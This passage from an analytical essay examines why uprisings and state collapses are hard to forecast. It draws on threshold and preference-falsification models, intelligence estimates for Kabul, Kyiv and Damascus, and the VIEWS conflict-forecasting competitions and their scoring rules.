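Neither this model, which covers only armed conflict, nor the Task Force's, which leaves out peaceful moves to democracy, was designed to forecast the fall of Mubarak. Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, aimed at the right kind of event. They turned four theories of protest into forecasting models:

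- Grievance theories, in which people rebel because of hardship or mistreatment.
- Modernisation theory, in which economic and social development creates a public that demands a say.
- Resource mobilisation, in which people protest when they have the organisations and other means to do so.
- Political opportunity, in which they protest when the political setting gives them an opening.

They scored each model on held-out data, using AUROC and the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The political-opportunity model did best, but its AUROC was only about 0.75. They then combined the strongest variables from all four models to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012, with mixed results.

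Chenoweth and Ulfelder took the poor forecasts as a sign that the choices of the people involved matter more than structural conditions. That may be right, but the forecasts could also be poor because variables are missing or yearly data are too coarse. Adding yearly counts of protests and other political events seems to help. A model trained on data up to 2008 that includes these counts gives Egypt about an even chance of an unarmed uprising in 2011, but still gives Jordan and Bahrain almost none.

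### A crowd of 100

There is also a theoretical reason to expect such forecasts to fail. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

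If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins and the riot ends with one rioter. A journalist might describe the original crowd as a mob and the new one as decent citizens watching a vandal, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. The outcome is very weak evidence about the average person in the crowd.

The same holds for a whole population. If *F*(*r*) is the share of people whose threshold is at most *r*, and a share *r* is protesting today, then *F*(*r*) will protest tomorrow. Protest settles where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the population. The result then depends on how widely they are spread:

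| Standard deviation of thresholds (percentage points) | Share protesting in normal times | Share that a shock must bring out to start a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 12 | 4% | 9% |
| 12.2 | 6% | just above 6% |
| 12.3 | nearly everyone | no shock needed |

The third column measures vulnerability. A protest by a tenth of the population would die out in the first country but bring in almost everyone in the third. Someone who knew the thresholds could therefore say which country was more fragile, but to predict an uprising they would also need to know when a large enough shock was coming. The countries in the bottom two rows are almost identical but have opposite outcomes.

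### People who hide their views

In Granovetter's example, an observer might in principle discover people's thresholds. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) explained why people living under a dictatorship would conceal them. People who dislike the government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

In the model, a person's private view *x* lies between 0, the government's position, and 1, the opposition's. *S* is the share of the public that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. People ignore the negligible effect of their own choice on the country. They get more rewards from siding with a larger camp, and pretending is more unpleasant the further the camp's position is from their real view. In the simplest version, siding with the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*) and siding with the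 opposition is worth *S* + *x*, so the person sides with the opposition once *S* is greater than 1 − *x*. Somebody with a private view of 0.7 joins when they expect more than 30% of the public to do so.

If the police impose a penalty *P* on opponents, the threshold rises to 1 − *x* + *P*/2. A rumour that soldiers will refuse to shoot reduces the expected penalty, which lowers everyone's threshold at once. A small event can therefore bring down a government that most people already hated privately years earlier. The Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert together in 1978–79 because their private views differed. Those who liked him most found it hardest to pretend otherwise, and some held out even after the monarchy fell.

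Kuran's evidence is that the participants themselves were surprised. In September 1977, when demonstrations had already begun, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. As late as December, a few weeks before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience that older people like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion.

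After a revolution, people who had hidden their anger describe it, and some who had supported the old regime hide their past support. Historians then find enough grievances to fit almost any theory of its causes, and the revolution looks inevitable.

*The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran 1995) applied the argument to future revolutions. The argument implies that some countries are less predictable than others. Where a government jails its critics and wins elections with 99% of the vote, its apparent popularity is poor evidence of real support, and it could collapse suddenly. Where people can complain freely, discontent tends to show up in polls and elections. A forecaster can identify regimes where much opposition may be hidden, but cannot tell whether or when a shock will come. This is compatible with the low risk that the Task Force's model gave to full autocracies,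 if such regimes rarely fall but do so with little warning.

### Could better surveys remove the surprise?

Pollsters can use a list experiment to measure opinions that are dangerous to express. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I support the president". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about half of the population supports the president, and no respondent has revealed their own view. Such a survey could show that a government is less popular than it looks.

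A poll would not reveal people's thresholds for joining a protest. In the bell-curve example, 6% of the population protests if the standard deviation of the thresholds is 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is 12.3. Estimating the standard deviation to within 0.1 would take nearly 30,000 honest answers, and the thresholds might shift before the polling was finished.

In 2010, the main unknown was whether other people would risk protesting, rather than whether they had grievances. Shamaileh (2019), in *Never out of Now*, notes that surveys had found substantial support for democracy in the Arab world before the uprisings, and that corruption there was no secret. Researchers can also use surveys to ask people whether they expect others to protest. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, cites studies of a Dutch union campaign, the West German anti-nuclear movement and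 the East German revolution of 1989. In all three, people who expected a larger turnout were more likely to protest themselves.

Kurzman, a sociologist who interviewed participants in the Iranian revolution, found that they could not predict their own behaviour. They asked relatives and strangers what was going to happen, and changed their minds as the answers changed. Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran opposition politician, was still urging Khomeini to accept the Shah's offer of elections less than four months before the monarchy fell. If people do not know their own thresholds for joining a protest, a questionnaire cannot measure them. This is also a problem for Kuran's model, which assumes that each person has a settled private view.

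Kurzman argues, more radically, that explaining a revolution by certain causes implies that someone who knew of them at the time would have expected it. If even the participants did not expect their own actions, the explanation is in doubt. *Response to Howard and Walters* (2014), from a symposium on the surprises of 1989 and 2011, instead treats explanation and prediction as separate tasks, so scholars can trace the causes of an uprising afterwards without being able to foresee the next one.

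### Does the theory predict anything?

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that observers can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising, because until then a nation of secret dissidents looks the same as a contented one. Cascade theorists can attribute a regime's fall to hidden dissent, and its survival either to the absence of such dissent or to the lack of a spark. Slee sees no way to decide which explanation for survival applies to Nazi Germany, which had no successful internal uprising.

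The objection is strong against using the theory to explain a particular revolution, but weaker against the general theory, which makes claims that could turn out false. If the theory is right, list experiments should find more hidden opposition in repressive countries than in free ones. People should also protest more when they expect others to, as the surveys Kurzman cites suggest. In 1998, in a passage Shamaileh quotes, Kuran wrote that the fall of one Arab autocracy might encourage hidden dissidents in others and set off a domino effect across much of the Arab world. This describes 2011 well, though the passage gives no date or probability.

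Slee also doubts that protesters find safety in numbers, which most cascade models assume. A government can ignore a small demonstration but not a huge one, and Tiananmen Square in 1989 did not become safer as it filled. People may instead join a large protest because it matters more, or because the conflict forces them to take sides. Threshold models can allow for this, since they require only that people respond to numbers, whatever their reason. But a forecaster needs to know the reason, because shooting at the crowd should empty the streets if people joined because they felt safe, but may fill them if people joined out of anger or loyalty.

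Cascade models also leave out institutions and shared identity, which Slee thinks is because they are hard to simulate. Gause's account of the armies supports the point about institutions. Large crowds gathered in both Egypt and Bahrain, so the number of protesters alone does not explain why Egypt's ruler fell and Bahrain's did not.

### How protest crossed borders

Shared Arab identity matters most in explaining how the protests spread between countries. Gause points out that Arab activists closely followed Iran's mass protests of 2009 but did not copy them. In 2011 they copied Tunisia's protests within weeks. Before the uprisings Gause, like many colleagues, had thought that the sense of belonging to one Arab nation had faded.

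In Kuran's terms, the news from Tunisia raised *S*, the support that Egyptians expected the opposition to have, without changing anyone's private view *x*. An Egyptian with a threshold of 30% who had expected 5% of the public to side with the opposition might now expect 35% and join the protests. Shamaileh likewise argues that the revolutions spread a belief that other people would share the risk of protesting. In Bahrain, that belief gave protesters false hope.

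The revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt could also discourage dissent elsewhere. Shamaileh compared surveys from Sudan around the time of the two revolutions and found that criticism of the government fell. The proposed explanation is that people who had recently lived through a long civil war feared the instability a successful uprising might bring. Respondents may instead have become more afraid to answer honestly, a problem Kuran's theory would predict for any such survey. Rulers also learned from Tunisia. Jordan and Morocco offered concessions, and Saudi Arabia's king announced more than $100 billion of new spending.

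The Task Force's model represented the influence of neighbouring countries only with a yes-or-no variable for four or more neighbours at war. Tunisia borders two countries and Egypt three, so the variable could never be "yes" for either. Libya and Syria have more neighbours, but a peaceful revolution next door would not have counted. The model also used data from two years earlier, whereas protests reached Cairo 39 days after Bouazizi set himself on fire. The PRIO simulations are better because they let war spread from country to country, but they move in yearly steps and don't let protest spread. A variable for this kind of contagion would have to measure whose example people follow, and change from week to week.

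### The youth protests of 2024 and 2025

A more recent wave of uprisings spread further. Student protests that began over job quotas drove out Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in August 2024. Nepal's government fell in September 2025 after it banned the main social media platforms, and Madagascar's fell that October after protests over water and power cuts, when part of the army joined the protesters. Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar share no language or border, but protesters in Nepal and Madagascar carried versions of the same pirate flag, from the Japanese comic *One Piece*, which Indonesians had flown that summer. Neither the Task Force, whose public work had already stopped, nor the PRIO team, which had forecast armed conflict, published a probability for uprisings like these.

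Nepal fits the theory of hidden preferences less well than Syria or Iran do, because Nepalis could criticise their government openly and had voted in 2022. But it does fit Slee's doubts about safety in numbers. Police killed at least 19 people on the first day of the protests. The next day, the prime minister resigned as crowds defied a curfew and set fire to parliament.

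## Estimates of collapse in Kabul, Kyiv and Damascus

Statistical models of instability mostly use yearly data, so they cannot follow a crisis from week to week. Intelligence services can use informants, intercepted calls and satellite images to revise their estimates whenever the news changes. Even so, they and outside analysts badly misjudged how long a government would last in three recent wars. In August 2021 US officials estimated that Kabul could hold out for up to 90 days, and it fell in four. In February 2022 they expected Russia to take Kyiv within days, but the city held. In late 2024 hardly anyone expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to lose power, and rebels drove him out in under two weeks.

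### The estimates for Kabul

On 14 April 2021, President Biden announced that all US troops would leave Afghanistan by 11 September. The Wall Street Journal later reviewed summaries of nearly two dozen classified reports on the country, in an article republished by Fox News. The CIA repeatedly warned of collapse, while the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) expected the government to keep Kabul. The table also includes an estimate that a US defence official gave Reuters, carried by Daily Sabah, and one from leaked minutes of a German crisis meeting, described in DW's *German spies saw Kabul fall as 'rather unlikely'* (2021).

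| Date in 2021 | Source | Estimate | Days until Kabul fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | CIA | The government would fall by the end of the year | 90 |
| 7 July | DIA | The government would hold Kabul | 39 |
| 23 July | Afghan ministers, in a DIA report | It would fall in September (foreign minister) or October (vice-president) | 23 |
| 11 August | US defence official | The Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and take it in 90 | 4 |
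| 13 August | German foreign intelligence | An immediate takeover was "rather unlikely" | 2 |

The estimates did not shorten steadily. The CIA's May forecast was literally correct, since the government fell before the end of the year, but less than a month later the agency issued a report on the prospects for a complete Taliban takeover "within two years". The DIA kept saying that Kabul would hold, partly because, according to one official, it did not explore collapse scenarios.

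One source of error was the choice of starting point. Senator Angus King recalled repeated testimony that the Afghan government would last six months or a year after US troops left. It fell two weeks before they finished leaving. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, thought the count should start from Biden's announcement of the withdrawal, because that was when the Taliban knew they would win. Six months from the announcement would have been mid-October, two months too late but closer than the end of February, which was six months after the troops finished leaving.

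The August estimate also did not reflect the pace of the Taliban's advance. If "could fall in 90 days" meant an even chance of falling within 90 days, with the same risk every day, the chance of a fall within four days was about 3%. Yet the Taliban had just taken nine of the 34 provincial capitals in six days, and at that pace they would have taken the other 25 in 17 more days. Anyone who gave Kabul 90 days was therefore assuming that the advance would slow sharply. Instead it became four times as fast, and the Taliban took 24 more capitals in the next four days.

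Officials disagree about how bad this failure was. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called the reports that Afghan forces could hold out longer "a swing and a miss", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military leaders testify ‘strategic failure’ followed years of mistakes in Afghanistan* (2021). William Burns, the CIA director, said the agency had described very troubling trends and could not have been expected to name the day President Ashraf Ghani would flee. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, judged the intelligence "fundamentally accurate" about the trajectory.

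Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that he had warned in autumn 2020 that a hasty withdrawal could cause a general collapse. His warning was about the outcome, but the evacuation plan depended on the timing. The administration meant to withdraw the troops quickly and keep the embassy staffed for months to process visas. When Kabul fell, the administration had to send thousands of troops back, and 13 US service members died during the evacuation.

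### What the United States had counted

*Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), states that the United States had spent nearly $90 billion on the Afghan forces and supplied more than 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles. It also states that in 2009 the United States agreed to a target of 352,000 soldiers and police. The actual headcount was doubtful because corrupt officials drew pay for "ghost soldiers" who did not exist. Khalid Payenda, a former finance minister, suggested that by summer 2021 there was hardly an army left.

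SIGAR found that US measures of progress focused on what went into the Afghan forces and what they produced, which hid corruption and poor leadership. The Pentagon changed its methods five times during the US troop surge, so nobody could track progress over the whole period. None of its tools measured morale or willingness to fight, and SIGAR concluded that this was why the military and the intelligence agencies overestimated how long the Afghan forces would last.

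Milley said in The Times of Israel's *US Joint Chiefs chairman calls Afghan war a 'strategic failure'* that the United States had stopped sending advisers into battle with Afghan units some years earlier and had lost sight of their real condition. "You can't measure the human heart with a machine," he said. As US bases closed, the agencies also lost places to collect intelligence from, and the CIA stopped its yearly district-by-district assessments.

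### Losing support everywhere at once

An Afghan garrison could survive a bad commander or a lost battle if others came to its aid, and that help came largely from the United States. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, then cut them back sharply after it signed a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban in February 2020. The Afghan air force tried to fill the gap, but it relied on foreign contractors for maintenance, and three-quarters of the US-funded maintainers left between April and June 2021. General Haibatullah Alizai, who led the army at the end, told SIGAR that contractors had been able to repair a Black Hawk helicopter in 24 hours. After June, the helicopters had to go to Dubai for weeks or months. Meanwhile the Taliban were cutting the roads, so more and more outposts needed those helicopters to deliver food and ammunition and evacuate the wounded.

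The withdrawal also changed what soldiers expected. US forces helped retake the city of Kunduz in 2015 and intervened when the Taliban attacked Ghazni in 2018, so a unit under siege had some reason to keep fighting. Many soldiers had also relied on the Americans to make the Afghan government pay them. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army corps in Helmand, told SIGAR that after the agreement the average soldier went into "survival mode". This change affected every unit, including those with plenty of ammunition.

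A forecaster who estimates the risk to each of a country's provinces correctly but treats the provinces as independent will badly underestimate the risk of a general collapse. Suppose that each of 34 provinces has a 5% chance of falling in a given month if outside support continues and a 90% chance if it ends, and that there is a 10% chance that it ends. Each province's overall risk is 13.5%. If the provinces were independent, the chance of losing more than half of them in the same month would be less than one in ten million. Because they all depend on the same support, it is 10%. The expected number of lost provinces is between four and five in both cases.

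An analyst could have looked back to 2015, when the Taliban captured Kunduz and the army corps in Helmand collapsed, but the defeats did not spread because the United States sent special forces and aircraft. Another precedent was Mohammad Najibullah, the Soviet-backed president who held on for three years after Soviet troops left in 1989. The historian Thomas Barfield credits his leadership, but Najibullah also kept receiving Soviet money and weapons, and fell within months of losing them. The number of foreign troops was a poor guide to how long a government would last. Whether its army still had working aircraft, food and pay mattered more.

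### How the surrenders spread

The Taliban took most districts by negotiation, according to SIGAR. They would surround an outpost, cut its supplies, and then telephone the commander or send village elders to offer safe passage, sometimes with cash. In Laghman province, elders negotiated for ten days with the commanders of seven outposts, and at least 120 soldiers and police gave up their weapons and went free. In May 2021, another 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered after private talks.

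A made-up example shows how one surrender leads to another. A commander believes that the garrison will survive 95% of the time if relief comes and 20% if it does not, and that the Taliban will honour a surrender 70% of the time. Holding out is then safer than surrendering if the chance of relief is above about 67%. When a neighbouring outpost surrenders, the road becomes more dangerous and relief less likely. If the Taliban let its soldiers go home, the commander also trusts their promise more. If that trust rises to 80%, holding out is safer only if the chance of relief is above 80%, even though relief has become less likely.

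This was a cascade like those in threshold models of protest, but here the Taliban lowered people's thresholds by negotiating with one commander at a time. They also falsely told some units that the United States had secretly agreed to give the Taliban the territory. A former senior official told SIGAR that unpaid police took the money and left, and that nearby soldiers, assuming the police had made a deal, panicked and ran too. The Taliban publicised each victory on social media, which helped them in the next negotiation.

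Afghan soldiers' willingness to fight was therefore not fixed. Some units fought to the last man, and the corps in Helmand kept fighting for two days after President Ghani fled. In Kabul, a squadron commander had 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots ready to defend the city on 14 August. After Ghani left the next day, anyone who could fly an aircraft went to Tajikistan or Uzbekistan.

### Kyiv, February 2022

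US agencies predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine accurately and well in advance, but they were wrong about what would happen next. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Worldwide Threats* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on 10 May 2022, records Senator Angus King's complaint that Congress had been told to expect Kyiv to fall in three or four days and the war to last two weeks. The war was in its eleventh week at the time of the hearing. Russia had given up on taking Kyiv in late March and moved its forces to the eastern region of Donbas.

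Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the DIA's director, said that analysts had compared the forces on each side and concluded that Ukraine would struggle against an army the size of Russia's. They had seen Russia's military reforms and its operations in Georgia and Syria, but from the outside they had not seen that the army was hollow, with few capable sergeants, poor leadership training and ineffective doctrine. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said that the United States probably had more insight into the Russian side than the Ukrainian.

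King thought the main omission was the Ukrainians' will to fight, along with President Volodymyr Zelensky's leadership. Berrier agreed that the forecast was "grossly wrong", but said it concerned Ukraine's capacity to fight, and that no intelligence assessment had found the Ukrainians unwilling. King replied that no assessment had found them willing either. Berrier also thought the agencies deserved credit overall because they had predicted the invasion. But the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also quoted him as saying that will was very difficult to assess and that "I did not do as well as I could have."

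Will and capacity are hard to separate. Afghan soldiers stopped fighting partly because they had no water, ammunition or air support, and Ukrainian units could make good use of their weapons because they were determined to stay. An analyst who forecasts capacity alone still assumes some level of will, stated or not.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine, like the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, hit a whole country at once, but local defeats did not spread. Russia captured one regional capital, Kherson, in the first week or so, and the others held. Foreign help mattered too, but much of it came later. Haines said Moscow had expected a quick victory to keep the United States and NATO from providing meaningful military aid. So how much support Ukraine could count on depended on whether it survived the first few weeks. The forecast of a quick defeat may also have reduced early aid, since a government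 has little reason to send heavy weapons to an ally it expects to lose within days. King argued that with a better prediction the United States could have helped the Ukrainians earlier.

By May, Berrier expected a prolonged stalemate and did not foresee a breakout by either side unless Russia mobilised. In September the Ukrainians broke through in the Kharkiv region and retook most of it in about a week, before Russia had mobilised.

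### Damascus, late 2024

Assad had survived thirteen years of civil war. The front lines had hardly moved since a ceasefire in March 2020, and his government held about two-thirds of the country. The Arab League had readmitted Syria in 2023, and Italy decided in 2024 to send back an ambassador. Both decisions were reasonable if one expected Assad to stay in power.

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from their enclave in north-west Syria. They took Aleppo in about three days, whereas the government had needed four years to recover the whole city earlier in the war. Hama fell on 5 December, and by the next day US officials were telling reporters that Assad could lose power within days. That forecast was right, but it came about two days before rebels entered Damascus and Assad fled to Russia on 8 December.

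Observers had judged Assad's strength by his territory, his troops and the allies who had rescued him before. By late 2024 those allies were much weaker. Russia, whose air force had turned the war in 2015, was fighting in Ukraine. Israel had killed many leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had supplied some of Assad's best infantry. Iran began withdrawing its officers as the rebels advanced. These developments were public, but few people considered them together and asked whether Assad's soldiers would still fight without their allies' help. On 4 December, Assad offered career soldiers a 50% pay rise, with no visible effect. Local bargains helped the rebels in Syria too. In Salamiyah, an Ismaili town near Hama, they negotiated their entry with the community's council. In Deraa in the south, according to rebels there, army officers withdrew in exchange for safe passage to Damascus.

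Officers from Assad's Alawite minority had stayed loyal for thirteen years, as Gause expected. But fear of losing their positions gave them a reason to fight only while winning seemed possible.

The three cases are also linked. If Kyiv had fallen in four days, Russia might have had more aircraft and troops to spare for Assad in 2024.

### A shared cause, or wide uncertainty?

The agencies overestimated how long Kabul would hold out and underestimated how long Kyiv would, and almost everyone wrongly expected Damascus to last. No simple correction would have fixed all three forecasts. For example, halving every estimate of how long a government would survive would have improved the Afghanistan forecast but worsened the Ukraine one.

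Analysts made these errors partly because, in each case, they gave most weight to what they could count and knew little about whether soldiers would fight in conditions they had not yet faced. That ignorance can make an estimate too long or too short, so it justifies wider uncertainty ranges rather than more pessimism. The estimate for Kabul was about 20 times too long, and the estimate for Kyiv was already about 20 times too short when King complained. A range that covered both errors would run from a twentieth of the central estimate to 20 times it, which for an estimate of 90 days means from less than a week to about five years.

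Such a range is probably too wide for an ordinary case, because these three wars are a biased sample. Congress holds hearings about surprises, not about governments that survive as expected. But even a narrower range would have shown planners in Kabul a real chance of collapse within two weeks.

Changes in outside backing seem more useful as a warning about governments that depend on a patron than as a general method for predicting the direction of forecasting errors. Support was ending in Afghanistan, weakening in Syria, and about to grow in Ukraine, which matches the direction of the error in all three cases. But such a pattern is easy to find once the outcomes are known, and Ukraine is a doubtful example. Its soldiers held Kyiv before most of the Western weapons arrived, when the United States had closed its embassy there. Analysts would have had to foresee both the resistance and the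 aid that followed from it.

Milley's remedy of having people on the ground would not be enough either. US troops had trained Ukrainian soldiers for years before the invasion. Iran had officers inside the Syrian armed forces, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said afterwards that the army's inability to resist and the speed of events had surprised Tehran.

### What the agencies changed

At the May 2022 hearing, Haines said the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, was reviewing how to judge both will and capacity and was looking at different methods. Berrier promised a broader approach to evaluating foreign armies that would draw more on what partner governments knew about them. Neither gave details in public.

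Opinion surveys are one possible way to estimate whether people will resist. The State Department's small intelligence bureau had reportedly been more optimistic about Ukrainian resistance than the larger agencies, partly because it paid attention to such surveys. But soldiers, like protesters, may not know in advance what they would do.

Outsiders can see little evidence that the forecasts improved. The Pentagon and the State Department declined to review SIGAR's interim draft and denied it access to their staff. The Pentagon later commented on the final version, praising some of its insights and disputing some of its conclusions. US officials recognised that Assad was in danger within about ten days of the first attack, and were no longer talking about 90 days. They may have learned from Kabul, or they may only have been responding to the fall of Hama, which had already happened by then.

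There is better evidence that officials have changed how they act on uncertain forecasts. In April 2023 the White House reported that it now ordered evacuations earlier when security was deteriorating, and that it had done so in Ethiopia and Ukraine. The United States had moved its remaining embassy staff out of Kyiv ten days before the invasion. The city was expected to fall but did not, and the diplomats returned in May 2022.

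## The VIEWS system and forecasts of deaths in conflict

VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, is a statistical system that publishes new forecasts every month. Researchers at PRIO and Uppsala University run it, and anyone can download its forecasts and code. By contrast, the Task Force's model used data from two years earlier, and the agencies watching Kabul and Kyiv relied mainly on their analysts' judgement.

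VIEWS forecasts deaths in armed conflict, which are an imperfect guide to institutional collapse. Kabul fell with little fighting in the city, while Ukraine's government has survived a war that kills tens of thousands of people a year. But deaths are easier to count than a government's loss of control, and counts exist for every country and month, so researchers can test these forecasts far more thoroughly than forecasts of state failure. The VIEWS team has twice invited other researchers to compete at forecasting conflict deaths.

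### What goes into a forecast

When Hegre, Allansson and colleagues introduced VIEWS in 2019, it covered only Africa and forecast up to 36 months ahead. It predicted the violence recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which relies largely on news reports. UCDP separates state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government, from fighting between other armed groups and from one-sided violence against civilians.

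The country forecasts now cover the whole world. VIEWS also makes forecasts for square cells half a degree of latitude and longitude across, or about 55 km near the equator. In 2024 these covered Africa and the Middle East, which together contain 13,110 cells. The predictors include past violence in and around each place, population, infant mortality, natural resources, climate and political institutions. VIEWS fits many models to different parts of these data and combines their forecasts into one, called an ensemble.

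### Mostly zeros, sometimes thousands

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that state-based conflict kills nobody in 87% of country-months (one country observed for one month). The share is about 99% for single grid cells. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on a new forecasting method, reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine and 17,427 in Israel and the Palestinian territories in the year to July 2025. About 60% of countries had no deaths that year.

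A single number is a poor forecast for data like these. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people next month, and will otherwise have no deaths. The average is 20 deaths, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. A country where a long insurgency kills about 20 people every month has the same average, but a government would prepare differently for the two situations.

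Averages can also mislead by falling below the most likely outcome. PRIO (2025) published forecasts for 2026 that put deaths in Ukraine below the 59,600 that UCDP had recorded so far in 2025, and deaths in Sudan below about 7,200. The model allows for either war ending, and PRIO acknowledged that its forecasts tend to be conservative. If a war has a 20% chance of ending at once and will otherwise kill 60,000 people a year, the average forecast is 48,000, although the most likely outcome is 60,000. But monthly updating helps. For example, the forecast for Sudan had more than doubled within a month as the fighting there got worse.

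### The escalation competition of 2020–21

The first competition asked teams to forecast changes in deaths from state-based conflict in Africa. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) reports that 15 teams took part. They had to submit forecasts by September 2020 for each month from October 2020 to March 2021, and they also forecast 2017–2019 as a further test. The organisers asked for changes because a model can score well on the level of violence just by predicting that wars and peace will both continue.

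Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in a post about the results on PRIO's website, concluded that models could predict changes better than a simple baseline over those six months. The organisers' later assessment was less favourable. Hegre and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, on common measures of error, most of the models had done worse than a baseline that always predicted no change, and that the models did badly when conflict broke out in previously peaceful places. These conclusions can both be true, since a few models did beat the baseline and the organisers used several scores, including a new one that rewarded models for getting the direction of a change right.

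The organisers also combined all the entries into an ensemble, which did significantly better than the average entry. This is an easy test to pass, because on squared error a plain average of several forecasts can never do worse than the forecasts do on average. If the truth is 100 deaths and two models forecast 40 and 120, their squared errors are 3,600 and 400, or 2,000 on average. The combined forecast of 80 has a squared error of 400. The gain grows with the disagreement between the models, so the result does show that the teams had found different things. A harder test is whether the ensemble beats the best single model.

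### The 2023/24 challenge and its three scores

For the second competition, which the German foreign ministry funded, the organisers asked for probability distributions instead of single numbers. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models. For each country or cell and each month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death counts, called draws, with each count appearing in proportion to its probability. With 1,000 draws, a forecast of a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 98% chance of none would consist of 20 entries of 1,000 and 980 zeros.

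The main test covered July 2024 to June 2025, and the teams had data only up to April 2024. Because one year might be unusual, they also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October.

The organisers also switched from the logarithm of deaths to raw counts, to reward models for forecasting above zero. With a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths and otherwise none, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 deaths on the raw scale but only about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. But raw counts also give large wars much more weight. A rise from 0 to 100 deaths is a tenth as large as a rise from 4,000 to 5,000 on the raw scale, compared with about 20 times as large on the logarithmic scale.

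The organisers used three scores, and on all of them lower is better.

- **The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** decides the main ranking. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer, and *y* is the actual number, the score adds up *F*(*x*)² over all values of *x* below *y* and (1 − *F*(*x*))² over all values from *y* upwards. For a forecast that gives a single number, this is just the size of the error in deaths.
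- **The logarithmic score** is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It is infinite if an event occurs that the forecast had ruled out. To avoid this, the organisers sorted death counts into 11 ranges (0, 1–2, 3–5 and so on, up to more than 1,000) and added one imaginary draw to each range.
- **The interval score** uses the range between the forecast's 5th and 95th percentiles. It charges for the width of that range, plus 20 times the distance by which the actual number falls outside it.

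These scores treat rare disasters differently. For the country with a 2% monthly chance of 1,000 deaths, the table compares a forecaster who states the true distribution with one who always forecasts zero.

| Score | Forecast | Month with no deaths | Month with 1,000 deaths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Always zero | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
| | True distribution | 0.4 | 960.4 | 19.6 |
| Plain logarithmic score | Always zero | 0 | infinite | infinite |
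| | True distribution | 0.03 | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| Logarithmic score with ranges | Always zero | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.21 |
| | True distribution | 0.04 | 5.6 | 0.15 |
| Interval score | Always zero | 0 | 20,000 | 400 |
| | True distribution | 0 | 20,000 | 400 |

Forecasting the true distribution gives a CRPS only 2% better on average than always forecasting zero. Always forecasting zero scores 0.4 points better in every month without an attack, and about 78% of years have no attack at all. When an attack does come, the true distribution scores 39.6 points better, which makes up for 99 quiet months. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so the true distribution must score best on average, but a year of results for a handful of countries will usually favour the forecaster who ignored the risk.

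The interval score is the same for both forecasts. Since 98% of the probability is at zero, both ends of the range are zero for both forecasters, as they will be for any disaster with a chance below 5%. The organisers did not use a wider range because 1,000 draws give unreliable estimates of the extreme percentiles. Of the three scores, only the logarithmic one differs clearly between the two forecasts, and it was secondary in the challenge.

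### A benchmark that copies the past year

For comparison, the organisers also scored some simple forecasts of their own. One, Conflictology, takes the deaths in a country in each of the last 12 months with data and treats these 12 numbers as equally likely outcomes for every month it forecasts. Weather forecasters have long used past records as a similar benchmark. The organisers added Conflictology late, on the advice of their scoring committee, but one team, Drauz and Becker, had entered a similar method from the start. In a preprint that described the entries before the test year began, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) noted that the Drauz and Becker model cannot, by definition, predict a change in trend.

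According to PRIO, Conflictology was leading the rankings for both countries and cells in February 2025, about halfway through the test year. The model described in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl, 2024) was close behind for countries. It sorts months into a few predefined states of conflict, simulates how a country might move between them, and draws a number of deaths suited to each state. A set of tree-based models from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich came second for cells.

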